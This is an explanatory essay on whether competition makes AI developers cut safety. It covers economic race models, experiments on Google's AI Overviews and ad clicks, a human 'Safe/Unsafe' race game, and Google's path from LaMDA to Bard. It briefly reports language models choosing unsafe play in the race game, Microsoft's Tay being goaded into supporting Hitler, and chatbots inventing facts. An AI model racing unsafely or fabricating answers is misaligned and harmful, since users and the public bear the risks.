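Banking provides evidence on whether companies with less franchise value take more risk. A bank's charter, its licence to operate, is valuable when competition is limited, and the bank loses that value if it fails. American deposit insurance charged banks a fixed rate however risky they were, which gave them a reason to take risks, yet it worked well for most of its first fifty years. Serious problems began in the early 1980s. *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) tests the explanation that growing competition had reduced the value of charters, so banks had less to lose and responded by holding riskier assets and less capital. The paper finds that bank risk rose as charter values fell.

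Later studies of the link gave mixed results. The comparison with AI is also loose, because users can leave an unreliable AI product at once, while insured depositors have little reason to leave a risky bank. The banking evidence still suggests that competition can make large incumbents less cautious.

### Companies that are behind

A challenger may also take risks because playing safe would leave it behind. For example, its product might be 10 points worse than the leader's in a market where every customer buys the better one. A dependable research method would improve the product by 5 points. A speculative method would have a one-in-five chance of improving it by 12 points and would otherwise achieve nothing. The speculative method produces a smaller improvement on average, but only it could win any customers.

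*R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader in a long race picks the safe technology and the laggard picks the risky one. In *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, Cabral and Anderson found the same pattern among patient competitors who are far enough ahead or behind. According to *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000), a laggard may even prefer a less promising method simply because the leader isn't using it. If both use the same method, they tend to succeed or fail together, and the laggard stays behind. But because the laggard's alternative is less promising, the leader's advantage grows on average.

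In other models, the laggard gives up instead. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, modeled a race in which both companies lose money if neither quits. Each company's chance of success grows with its experience, so the one that started first will be the first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile whatever its rival does. The follower foresees this and quits at the start, even if it is only slightly behind. But it stays in if it has a real chance of overtaking the leader, for example through an early breakthrough or because the leader is slow to learn of its progress.

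*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models two competitors who pay to stay in a race and can each make steady progress or gamble. The follower gambles as long as it is within reach of the leader, however poor the odds, and drops out once it is too far behind. A bigger prize keeps it gambling for longer. If the gamble is moderately attractive, the leader also takes it when the follower is about to quit, hoping to end the race. So a company with little to lose should gamble if it is slightly behind but quit if it is too far behind to catch up.

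In these models, the risk is that research fails, and the company that takes the risk bears the loss. An unusual research method does not necessarily lead to a dangerous product. The models apply to accidents only if the company tries to catch up by cutting something that protects other people, such as testing. A company that is behind in one market may also have a lot to lose in another. For example, a disastrous Bing chatbot could have damaged Microsoft's reputation with the businesses that buy its office software.

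### Early models of AI races

In models of AI races, an accident usually harms every developer, including careful ones. An early example is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) summarises it as a model in which developers decide once how much safety to sacrifice for speed.

In a simple example, two developers have equal chances of winning a prize of 100. If one cuts safety while the other is careful, its chance of winning rises to 75%, but if it wins, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Each can expect 50 if both are careful, but 67.5 if it alone cuts safety, so each is tempted to do so. If both cut safety, their chances of winning are equal and each can expect only 45. Neither will go back to being careful alone, because it could then expect only 25.

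The result changes if the loser gets 80 instead of nothing. If both developers are careful, each can expect 90, while cutting safety alone would bring only 87.5, so neither has a reason to do it. But a developer that expects its rival to cut safety still does slightly better by cutting it too, with 81 instead of 79. It is therefore stable for both to be careful or for both to cut safety, and which occurs depends on what each expects of the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the size of the winner's advantage similarly, in a model where a frontrunner and a laggard each choose between racing and a moratorium.

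Later models included learning over time. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe modeled a race to deploy a risky technology, in which a developer that waits can learn more and release something safer but may lose the race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), safety knowledge also builds up over time, at a rate that neither competitor can change. The paper lists this as a limitation because real developers choose how much to spend on safety research.

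### Racing and pacing

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives the most detailed account of when profit-seeking developers would slow down without government intervention. It was published in September 2026, when several heads of AI companies called for slower development. In its model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, and can change speed at any time. The level of AI that safety research and institutions can cope with also rises, but more slowly than a company can develop at full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays at or below that level. Above it, both companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

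Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both companies always develop at full speed. In the pacing pattern, companies that are level with each other and with safety develop only as fast as safety advances. They ask when each pattern is an equilibrium, meaning that neither company would gain by abandoning it alone.

In one of their numerical examples, a company's profit grows at a rate of 2 with its own progress and shrinks at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and safety improves at half of full speed. If both companies race instead of pacing, each progresses faster by half a unit per period. This raises the growth rate of each company's profit by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. If the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes, is below 0.5, racing is worthwhile for each company even when both do it.

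If a rival will race whatever the company does, the company would give up growth of 0.5 × 2 = 1 by slowing down. It will therefore keep racing unless the hazard is above 1.

| Hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1 | No | Yes |

Between 0.5 and 1, both companies would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. This middle range exists because each company's progress takes profit from the other. Without that effect, the two limits would be equal.

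The table also implies that companies restrain themselves only when the danger is large enough to threaten their profits. They would still race if a risk was modest for them but terrible for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies counted some of society's losses as their own. They also show that faster progress in safety and greater patience favour pacing.

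### Why the follower always races

In the pacing pattern, the follower develops at full speed until it catches up, and the leader slows down or pauses to let it, provided the leader is not already too far ahead of safety. The follower can race because the hazard depends only on the more advanced company. In the release threshold, the follower's q is zero, so it has no reason to hold back. It also has a reason to hurry, because the longer it takes to catch up, the less attractive waiting becomes for the leader.

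Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a leader whose capability is 0.20, equal to the level of safety, and a follower at 0.10. If the leader slows to the pace of safety, the follower catches up, and if both then keep to that pace, the danger never arises. But if the follower will race forever, slowing down only loses the leader its lead. The leader would then earn 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit by slowing temporarily, compared with 0.3448 by racing at once. That small difference is enough to make a purely self-interested leader race.

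In this model, a challenger creates danger only when it catches up with or overtakes the leader, so developing at full speed is not necessarily reckless. The assumption that only leading systems create danger is less convincing for harms that depend on how many unsafe systems are in use, such as fraud, because less advanced systems can add to those.

### What profits at stake do to a race

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, how careful companies are depends on the percentage by which further progress raises their profits, not on how large those profits are. If every profit doubled, a disaster would destroy twice as much, but progress would also earn twice as much, so the companies would make the same choices. In the model, a company that stops can never restart. Once its rival has stopped, a company continues as long as the percentage growth in its profit per period exceeds the hazard.

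Neither model includes an older business, but this rule suggests how one would affect the risk a company takes. A company that raises its AI profit from 10 to 11 increases its total profit by 10% if AI is its only business. If it also earns 90 from search advertising that a disaster would destroy, the same progress raises its total profit by only 1%, so it should stop at a much lower hazard. The percentage would be smaller still if the AI product took revenue from search. As AI's share of the company's profit grows, this source of restraint weakens, even though the company has more to lose in dollars.

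### Hidden capabilities and trust

Companies often use models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not know how advanced those models are. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh allow for this by adding a fixed delay before a new model becomes public. A company that has agreed to pace can race in secret during the delay and build up a lead before its rival reacts. Pacing fails whatever the delay if the hazard is below the lower limit, and can survive any delay if the hazard is above the upper limit. Between the two limits, it survives only if the delay is short enough.

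With the profit figures above and a constant hazard of 0.6, their formula gives a longest workable delay of about 0.09 periods. At a hazard of 0.9, it is about 0.6 periods, because cheating is then more dangerous for the company that cheats. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, a research group that tests AI models, could shorten the delay by working inside the companies. Their version assumes that an AI model creates risk only once it is public, so it leaves out accidents with internal models, which secrecy might make more likely.

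However, openness does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* adds the possibility of a rival that will never stop. If trust in the rival is low, both companies race until disaster strikes. If trust is moderate, faster news of the rival's decisions can at first make things worse, because each company would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Once the news arrives fast enough, stopping early becomes stable again.

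### How much of the race is for the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate two reasons for racing. A developer that speeds up is more likely to win the market, and it bears only part of the danger it adds, because a catastrophe would destroy its rivals' businesses too. Gan's scenario covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. At the pace that is best for them jointly, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe.

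When Gan removes competition for the market first, more than 90% of the gap in risk closes. The share depends on which cause is removed first. It averages 65% over both orders, or 44% in a milder scenario where racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe. Restraint by one developer achieves much less than a rule for all developers, because its rivals slow down only partly.

These percentages illustrate the model and are not measurements of real companies. The 75% figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into research, then set competition for the prize at the strength that would make this their best choice. Any other reason to hurry, such as a belief that the danger is small, would therefore appear in the results as competition for the prize. Gan also left sales to customers out of the developers'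 payoffs, so no developer in the model has an existing product to cannibalise.

### When competition makes products safer

Competition has a different effect when an accident mainly hurts the company that sold the product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider and several competing businesses that build on its AI, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training and negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can then pay for further training before they compete for customers.

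An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from the others, so each spends more on safety than is best for the industry's total profit. The provider may spend too little, because its training helps every agency but it receives only part of the benefit in fees. If it spends more, the agencies cut back on their own training, but never by enough to reduce the total. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, where a careful company would suffer along with a careless one and so gain no such advantage.

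Whether the law holds the provider or the agencies responsible may matter less than one might expect. If a regulator moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match, and spending on safety stays the same. Adding new liability gives both sides more reason to prevent accidents, but it also lowers profits and output, which reduces the return on safety spending. Minimum safety standards raise that spending, although a very strict standard could make the provider leave the market.

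## Controlled experiments

The models assume that an AI product takes profit from an older one, and that a company with little to lose accepts more risk. Researchers have begun to test both assumptions, but so far only on search users, paid volunteers and managers of small teams rather than the executives who decide on releases.

### Do AI summaries cost Google ad clicks?

Testing whether AI Overviews reduce clicks on Google's ads requires comparing the same kinds of search with and without the summary, but Google controls when the summaries appear. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) therefore used a browser extension that removed the summary and moved the other results up into its place.

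The experiment included 1,065 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All of them used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, on a desktop computer. They were randomly assigned to three groups for two weeks in January and February 2026: 396 saw Google as usual, 374 had their AI Overviews hidden, and 295 were sent to AI Mode whenever they searched. Over 95% of people in the first two groups said afterwards that they had noticed no change or weren't sure, so hardly anyone can have behaved differently because they had guessed the purpose.

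Google offered a summary on roughly 42% of searches. The marketing news site PPC Land reports the results from the revised paper of June 2026. On searches with a summary, people clicked through to outside websites 0.37 times per search, compared with 0.62 times when the extension hid the summary. The summaries therefore cut these clicks by about 40% and raised the share of searches without any such click from 54% to 73%. When Google offered no summary for the extension to hide, the two groups clicked about equally often.

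Clicks on ads did not change detectably. The April draft has slightly different figures from the revision, but it allows a fuller comparison.

| Clicks per search | Summary shown | Summary hidden | Google offered no summary (usual version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside websites, unpaid | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Sponsored results | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Google's own features, such as image results | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

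Over two weeks on desktop computers, the summaries greatly reduced visits to publishers, but the experiment detected no loss of ad clicks for Google. The lost visits were also typical in engagement. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that people engaged with the websites they reached just as much in either group.

The publishers' loss can still create legal risk for Google, though that is different from losing ad sales. According to PPC Land, Penske Media sued Google over AI Overviews in September 2025, and the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation that December.

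### How much the missing ad loss proves

People clicked on an ad about once per fifty searches that had a summary. A difference of 0.004 clicks per search would round to zero in the table but would equal a fifth of Google's ad clicks on those searches. Agarwal and Sen acknowledge that they may have had too little data to detect small effects here.

In *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) calculated that 125 people per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points in clicks. They ended up with about three times that many in each of the two main groups, which is ample for clicks on ordinary results. But five points is more than double the entire rate of sponsored clicks, which suggests they planned the experiment around ordinary clicks rather than sponsored ones.

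The effect on the number of searches is also uncertain. People with summaries hidden made about five fewer searches over the two weeks than the others, who made about 98, but the margin of error runs from 22% fewer to 12% more. Changes much smaller than either would matter to a business of Google's size. For ads, the extension recorded only whether people clicked, not what the advertiser paid.

A bigger problem is that the extension could hide only the summaries Google had chosen to show. In the group that saw Google as usual, people clicked on ads two and a half times as often when there was no summary. Summaries appeared in 43% of that group's searches, but those searches produced only about a quarter of its ad clicks, based on these rounded figures.

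Agarwal and Sen found that hiding Google's summaries made little difference to ad clicks. This could be because Google, fearing lost revenue, already keeps summaries off the searches where they would reduce ad revenue most. It could also be because 71% of the searches in the revised paper were requests for information, which seldom interest advertisers. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to add summaries to searches where Google doesn't show them and measure the effect on ad clicks.

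An experiment in 2026 can't show what Google's managers could reasonably have expected in 2022. Google had been showing AI Overviews to the American public since May 2024, so by 2026 it had had well over a year to adjust them and the ads around them.

The experiment also doesn't measure what Google gained. In *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Sen suggested to the analyst Eric Seufert that Google may have introduced the summaries to compete with chatbots. If so, Google benefits by keeping some people who would otherwise have left. But the experiment included only people who still used Google as their main search engine, and two weeks is a short time to change that habit. In the terms of the earlier models, the experiment measures part of the cost of launching and leaves out pre-emption.

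People whose summaries were hidden were just as satisfied with Google as people who saw them, and found information just as easy to get. This suggests that the public may lose little if a company delays such a product, although Agarwal cautioned in the Seufert interview that people might forget a small gain in convenience by the end of two weeks.

### AI Mode and the people who left

AI Mode is a better test of cannibalisation than a summary, because it replaces the ordinary results page and Google says it earns less from searches there. PPC Land reports that people in the AI Mode group clicked through to outside websites 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.53 for people using Google as usual. That comparison covers all searches, including those that would not have triggered a summary.

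Agarwal and Sen treat this part of the experiment as exploratory because so many people dropped out. Some uninstalled the extension, and others installed a second one that forced Google back to a plain page of links. Random assignment makes groups comparable only while people stay in them. If people who like visiting websites were the first to leave, those who remained would have clicked less on any version of Google, and the gap in clicks between the groups would exaggerate the effect of AI Mode.

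Agarwal and Sen also counted each AI Mode conversation as one search, even though it can contain several questions. This raises the number of clicks per search, which biases the result in the other direction. It isn't possible to say which bias is larger. For this group they compared only clicks to outside websites, so the experiment doesn't show how AI Mode affects advertising.

Even the people who stayed rated their satisfaction with Google more than a point lower, on a five-point scale, than people with the usual version did. Those who had left would probably have rated it lower still. However, the extension sent people to AI Mode for every search, including the ones where they only wanted to find a particular website. People who choose AI Mode for a complicated question may like it much more.

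Ratings this poor would give even a company that cared nothing about ad revenue good reason to keep AI Mode as an option beside the ordinary page. We therefore can't tell from this design whether Google was motivated by poor quality or by fear of losing revenue.

### Why other click studies disagree

Most other research on AI Overviews compares searches that had a summary with searches that didn't, or one period with another. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, makes the first kind of comparison, using browsing data from 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one.

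The comparison may be misleading because the two sets of searches differ. Someone who types the name of a bank wants to go to the bank's website, while someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may need only the answer. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and wording of each search and for people's individual habits, and the odds of a click were still about half as high when there was a summary, but they say their data can't establish cause. They collected the results pages in April, up to six weeks after the searches, so some pages may have gained or lost a summary in between. PPC Land reports that Google dismissed the figures Pew published in July 2025, complaining of "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset".

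The click rate fell by nearly half in Pew's data when a summary appeared, close to the 40% fall in the experiment. But on searches without a summary, people in the experiment clicked through about half the time, compared with 15% in Pew's data. Part of that gap arises because Pew looked only at the next page a person opened and counted every return to the results page as a new visit, whereas Agarwal and Sen counted all the clicks that followed a search.

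The experiment also shows how accurate a simple comparison would have been. Without their extension, Agarwal and Sen could have compared searches with and without summaries among people using Google as usual. For outside websites, the table gives 0.38 with summaries and 0.63 without, a fall of 40%, which is very close to the true effect of 38% in that draft.

Comparing searches that trigger a summary with searches that don't would have given a badly wrong estimate of how summaries affect ad clicks. The figures are 0.02 with a summary and 0.05 without, which suggests a fall of about 60%, but hiding the summaries made no detectable difference. People seldom click on ads in the kinds of search that trigger a summary, whether they see the summary or not.

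Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, tracked 42 client organisations and found that, for searches with AI Overviews, the click-through rate fell by 68% on paid results and 61% on unpaid results between June 2024 and September 2025. PPC Land, which reports these figures, points out that comparisons of this type can't rule out other changes over the same period, which is a reason to be careful with them.

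Several changes could have lowered the paid rate without Google losing close to 68% of its ad clicks. One is the spread of AI Overviews. Pew found them on 18% of searches in March 2025, and Agarwal and Sen found them on about 42% in early 2026, though the two studies had different participants. As summaries appear on new kinds of searches, the average rate for searches with a summary changes even if nobody's behaviour does.

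A drop in an advertiser's click-through rate also doesn't necessarily mean that Google gets fewer ad clicks. If Google shows four ads where it used to show two, and people click on ads as often as before, the average rate per ad halves while Google's total clicks stay the same. It isn't known whether this happened to Seer's clients. The experiment is better evidence of what the summaries caused, while Seer's figures better reflect what some advertisers experienced.

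### Do people who are behind take more risk?

Several of the race models predict that a company will gamble if it has fallen behind. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, using an online game in which two people each played a company developing a technology. They ran the game between June 2024 and July 2025.

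In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half and earned more points that round. Players earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 points each if both chose Unsafe. If they differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

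At the end of the race, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. A player who lost the race faced no setback.

The figures below show what these rules reward. They are the first player's average earnings when two players each stick to one choice for nine rounds, the average length of a game, with a maximum risk of 60%.

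| First player's choice | Rival always plays Safe | Rival always plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | 48.6 | 27.2 |

A player does better by matching its rival's choice, Safe or Unsafe, as in the earlier race example where the loser received 80. With a maximum risk of 10%, Unsafe is better against either kind of rival.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and both failed. They expected people to play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the rate was 56% in both versions. They also expected people's willingness to take risks, measured by a choice of gambles in a separate task, to affect how often they played Unsafe, but it had no detectable effect.

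The researchers added the 10% version after seeing early results, and players in that version played Unsafe 64% of the time. This suggests that players paid some attention to risk. But the versions ran in different months with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69% of players in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version. Once they adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the researchers found no statistically significant differences between versions.

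The findings about rivalry come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after the planned tests had failed. These analyses used 2,888 decisions by 338 people to estimate what predicted an unsafe choice.

The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. The coefficient for the rival having just played Unsafe was 0.607 on a logarithmic scale (p = 0.002), which means that someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65% of the time. The coefficient for race position was −0.296 for each step ahead (p = 0.048), so being one step behind would raise a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to about 57%.

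The evidence for the position result is much weaker than the paper's title implies. The result holds only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. The estimates reverse if a player had just chosen Unsafe, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. The coefficient also loses statistical significance (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out each person's first choice. In simpler models that estimate one position effect for all situations, the coefficient has the opposite sign.

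The evidence for copying is stronger, but the effect may be smaller than it looks. In the preregistered type of analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the coefficient for copying is 0.282 and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057), as does the effect of position (p = 0.064). Part of the larger figure could come from reckless people being paired by chance, which would look like copying.

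Even a solid result on position would have tested the claim about companies with little to lose only indirectly. No player began with an existing business that a setback could destroy, and everyone competed for the same £2. Players who fell behind did have less at risk, much like the follower in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because losers were exempt from setbacks. The effect of position was surprisingly weak, given how strongly the rules encouraged trailing players to gamble.

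The unsafe choice also endangered only the person who made it. A developer that cuts back on testing may harm its users and everyone else, and people might hesitate either more or less when others are at risk.

### The same race with language models

Fernández Domingos, Han and other researchers later repeated the game with AI models as the players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compared seven language models with the human participants over the first five rounds. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 17% of the time, people 56%, and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%.

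The models responded differently to falling behind. In games with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. This fits the idea that players who fall behind take risks out of desperation. But when the researchers told it to play an executive with a taste for risk, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 50% of the time in last place and 63% in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time regardless of its position.

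The reversal probably occurs because unsafe choices move players forward faster, so the players in front tend to be those who were reckless from the start. The same explanation applies to the human data. Because a player's position partly reflects past risk-taking, its effect is hard to isolate.

Language models may not follow the game at all. Pham and colleagues questioned one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. They also found that a one-line description of the executive's attitude to risk could change a model's rate of unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. These results show how strongly prompts can influence models, but they provide very little evidence about how companies behave.

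Pham and colleagues also checked the human data, which is more useful for the original question. They reran the earlier analysis and got coefficients of 0.606 for copying and −0.295 for position, almost identical to the published ones. This rules out a calculation error, but it doesn't make the findings more general, because the participants are the same people.

### Managers who learn what AI displaces

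A company's decision to use AI depends partly on managers well below the top, who may have their own interests to protect. For *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, a Melbourne Institute working paper, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain in November 2025. Each manager watched one of three two-minute videos, which either summarised evidence that AI makes workers more productive, summarised evidence that it displaces them, or listed neutral facts about AI companies.

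The video about displacement reduced managers' intention to adopt AI in their teams, and their willingness to argue for it at work, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two in three managers who watched it scored below the average of those who had seen the neutral video. The productivity video had no effect on average, probably because most managers were already convinced. Before watching anything, about 70% expected their teams to use more AI over the coming year. The productivity video did make managers whose teams rarely used AI somewhat more willing to argue for it.

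Managers wanted both less AI and fewer people, whereas one might expect them to want more AI if they had simply concluded that it could replace staff. Their hiring plans fell by 0.2 standard deviations, and the managers who had been planning to expand their teams reduced their demand for AI the most. Merritt and colleagues read this as a preference for keeping things as they are.

This does not contradict the advice from Chandy and co-authors that talk of obsolescence spurs a dominant company to act, because the threats are different. When a rival's technology makes a product obsolete, the whole company is in danger, and adopting the technology may be its only way to survive. But a manager who adopts AI that makes a team obsolete brings the danger closer to their own people.

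The experiment concerns staff. None of the videos told managers that AI would reduce their company's sales, and the managers were deciding whether to use AI rather than whether to sell it. The result is therefore better evidence of organisational friction than of cannibalisation. The two are hard to separate at a law firm or consultancy, because the firm bills for the hours of the employees AI would displace, so a partner who resists an AI tool could be protecting colleagues, fees or both.

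Merritt and colleagues also measured managers' intentions a few minutes after a video, when nothing depended on the answers. A manager with a budget to meet and a boss who wants AI might feel differently a month later. The video also seems to have made managers more negative about AI in general. It lowered their view of AI's benefits as well as raising their view of its risks, and the two changes explain about equal parts of the effect.

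### The missing experiment

No experiment has yet tested a company's own release decision with its revenue at stake. Companies have probably run the closest experiments internally. Agarwal said in the Seufert interview that the ideal study of AI Overviews would cover millions of users with Google's cooperation, and that Google "must have done that internally". Such a test would measure how much advertising revenue the summaries cost Google, but it wouldn't show how managers respond to the result.

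A small experiment could test that response without much difficulty. An experimenter could offer two groups of people the same product to launch, with the same chance of an accident, and give only one group an existing income that the launch would reduce. If that group waited longer, the replacement effect would be the only explanation. To isolate franchise value, a third group could have an existing income that a successful launch would not affect but an accident would eliminate. The stakes would be only a few pounds, as in the race game, but the design would separate two motives that an outside observer could not tell apart.

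A large company could vary how it pays its product managers. Some would lose part of their bonus when a new AI product took sales from an old one, and others would not. The company could then compare how soon each group asked to launch a new product. This would be a real-life version of Igami's simulated independent ventures.

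## Google Search from 2020 to 2026

Google described a chatbot called Meena in a 2020 research paper but did not release a chatbot to the public until 2023. Meena was an early version of a product that now competes with search engines, and Google earned most of its money from search advertising during those years. By 2026 it was steering people towards AI Mode, despite the lower revenue per search. Fear of losing revenue might explain the delay, but it less easily explains why Google then moved so quickly.

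### The chatbots Google kept to itself

Most of the detail about the early years comes from current and former employees who spoke to The Wall Street Journal in early 2023 for a report that Fox Business republished as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. The chatbot Meena began as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, and was trained on 40 billion words of social-media conversation. Its team wanted to give outsiders at least limited access, as OpenAI had done when it shared an early language model with researchers. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on Meena until 2020, said Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

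Google had adopted those principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a military drone project. Some staff also remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Hitler.

Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, later joined the project, and the team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. In May 2021 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, played two recorded conversations with LaMDA at the company's annual conference, but the audience could not try it. LaMDA spoke as Pluto in one conversation and as a paper aeroplane in the other.

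The team behind Google Assistant, a voice assistant with more than 500 million monthly users, tested LaMDA for answering questions, but executives did not go as far as a public demo. Google also considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May 2022 conference. According to Blake Lemoine, then a Google engineer, the company dropped the idea after his belief that LaMDA was sentient started arguments among its staff.

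Nobody in these accounts mentions advertising as the reason for a particular refusal, but an executive who was worried about ads would probably not have told the researchers. Google's refusal to release LaMDA in Assistant is stronger evidence. People used Assistant mainly for jobs like checking the weather and scheduling appointments, which few advertisers would pay to appear beside. A company that cared only about protecting search ads could have released LaMDA there with little risk to its ad revenue. The refusal suggests that Google had other concerns, although its executives may have expected a clever enough Assistant to take questions away from search as well.

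### Ten weeks from ChatGPT to Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. At a Google staff meeting that December, one of the most popular questions was whether the company had missed an opportunity, given that it already had LaMDA. According to CNBC's report, reposted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*, Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, answered that wrong answers carried much more "reputational risk" for Google than for a start-up, so Google was moving more conservatively. He also said the technology was not ready for a broad release.

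Google's caution ended soon after ChatGPT's launch. Alphabet's shares fell 12% in the five weeks after the launch, and The New York Times reported that the company had declared a "code red". Pichai later denied declaring one but said he had been asking teams to "move with urgency" (Kahn, 2023, *Inside Google’s scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business*). Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, became active in the company again, and Brin reportedly helped to write code. Google announced a chatbot called Bard on 6 February 2023, just under ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch and the day before Microsoft's Bing event.

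Bard drew on the LaMDA work, so Google did not need to invent a new kind of system in those weeks, but it did need people to rate the chatbot's answers. Developers use such ratings to train a chatbot to give answers like the best-rated ones, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, which gave OpenAI many conversations to learn from, and Google used contractors to catch up. One contractor said that raters had as little as five minutes to judge detailed answers on subjects such as the origins of the American Civil War. Contractors feared that the rush would make Bard unsafe. Google replied that their ratings were only one of many things it used to train and test the chatbot.

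Google's internal review seems to have come under similar pressure. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that before Google released Bard, Jen Gennai, who led the company's AI governance work, had overruled members of her team who thought the product could cause harm and was not ready. Gennai said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch.

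Bard made its first public mistake before most people could use it. A screenshot in Google's announcement showed Bard crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, but a telescope on Earth had taken that picture in 2004. Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in the 48 hours after journalists reported the error. The loss gives Dean's worry some support, although some investors may have sold because Microsoft had demonstrated its new Bing that same week.

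### What held Google back

Pichai has since attributed the delay to concerns about quality and safety. According to Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026), he said on a podcast in April 2026 that LaMDA still gave answers that might be dangerous or inconsistent and had not been trained enough on human feedback. He compared Google's late start to its entry into online video, where it succeeded without being first.

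Quality was a real problem. People who had used tools built on LaMDA told the Journal that the tools sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist. But poor quality can't explain why the delay ended when it did, because Bard was still making things up when Google announced it. The standard for release had changed more than the product had. Google told the Journal that, with so much excitement about chatbots, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect.

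LaMDA's lack of training on human feedback also does little to explain why Google didn't release it sooner. OpenAI had publicly described the method by early 2022, and Google found raters quickly once it wanted them. Google may not have given LaMDA that training because it had no firm plan to release the model.

Google's concern for its reputation fits the timing better. Dean gave this reason at the time, whereas Pichai gave his more than three years later, although Dean too was defending the company, in his case to worried staff. ChatGPT also reduced the risk to Google's reputation by getting millions of people used to a chatbot that made confident mistakes. Jack Krawczyk, a senior product director on Bard, told Kahn that hallucination, the tendency to invent facts, had held LaMDA back. He said Google had been waiting for a sign that users were ready for a chatbot despite this problem, and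 started to see such signs in autumn 2022.

The Journal's sources said that years of controversy had made Google's executives wary of public AI demos. The executives worried about Google's reputation and about the search-advertising business, which brought in most of Alphabet's $283 billion of revenue in 2022. People can cite this as evidence that Google was protecting its advertising, but fear of a demo going wrong is concern for the value of the existing business, not fear that a new product would cannibalise it.

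Kahn comes closer to describing cannibalisation when he points out that a chatbot's answer leaves far less room for ads than a page of links does. However, he does not name an executive who held LaMDA back for that reason. Google had a financial motive to delay, but there is little evidence that anyone acted on it.

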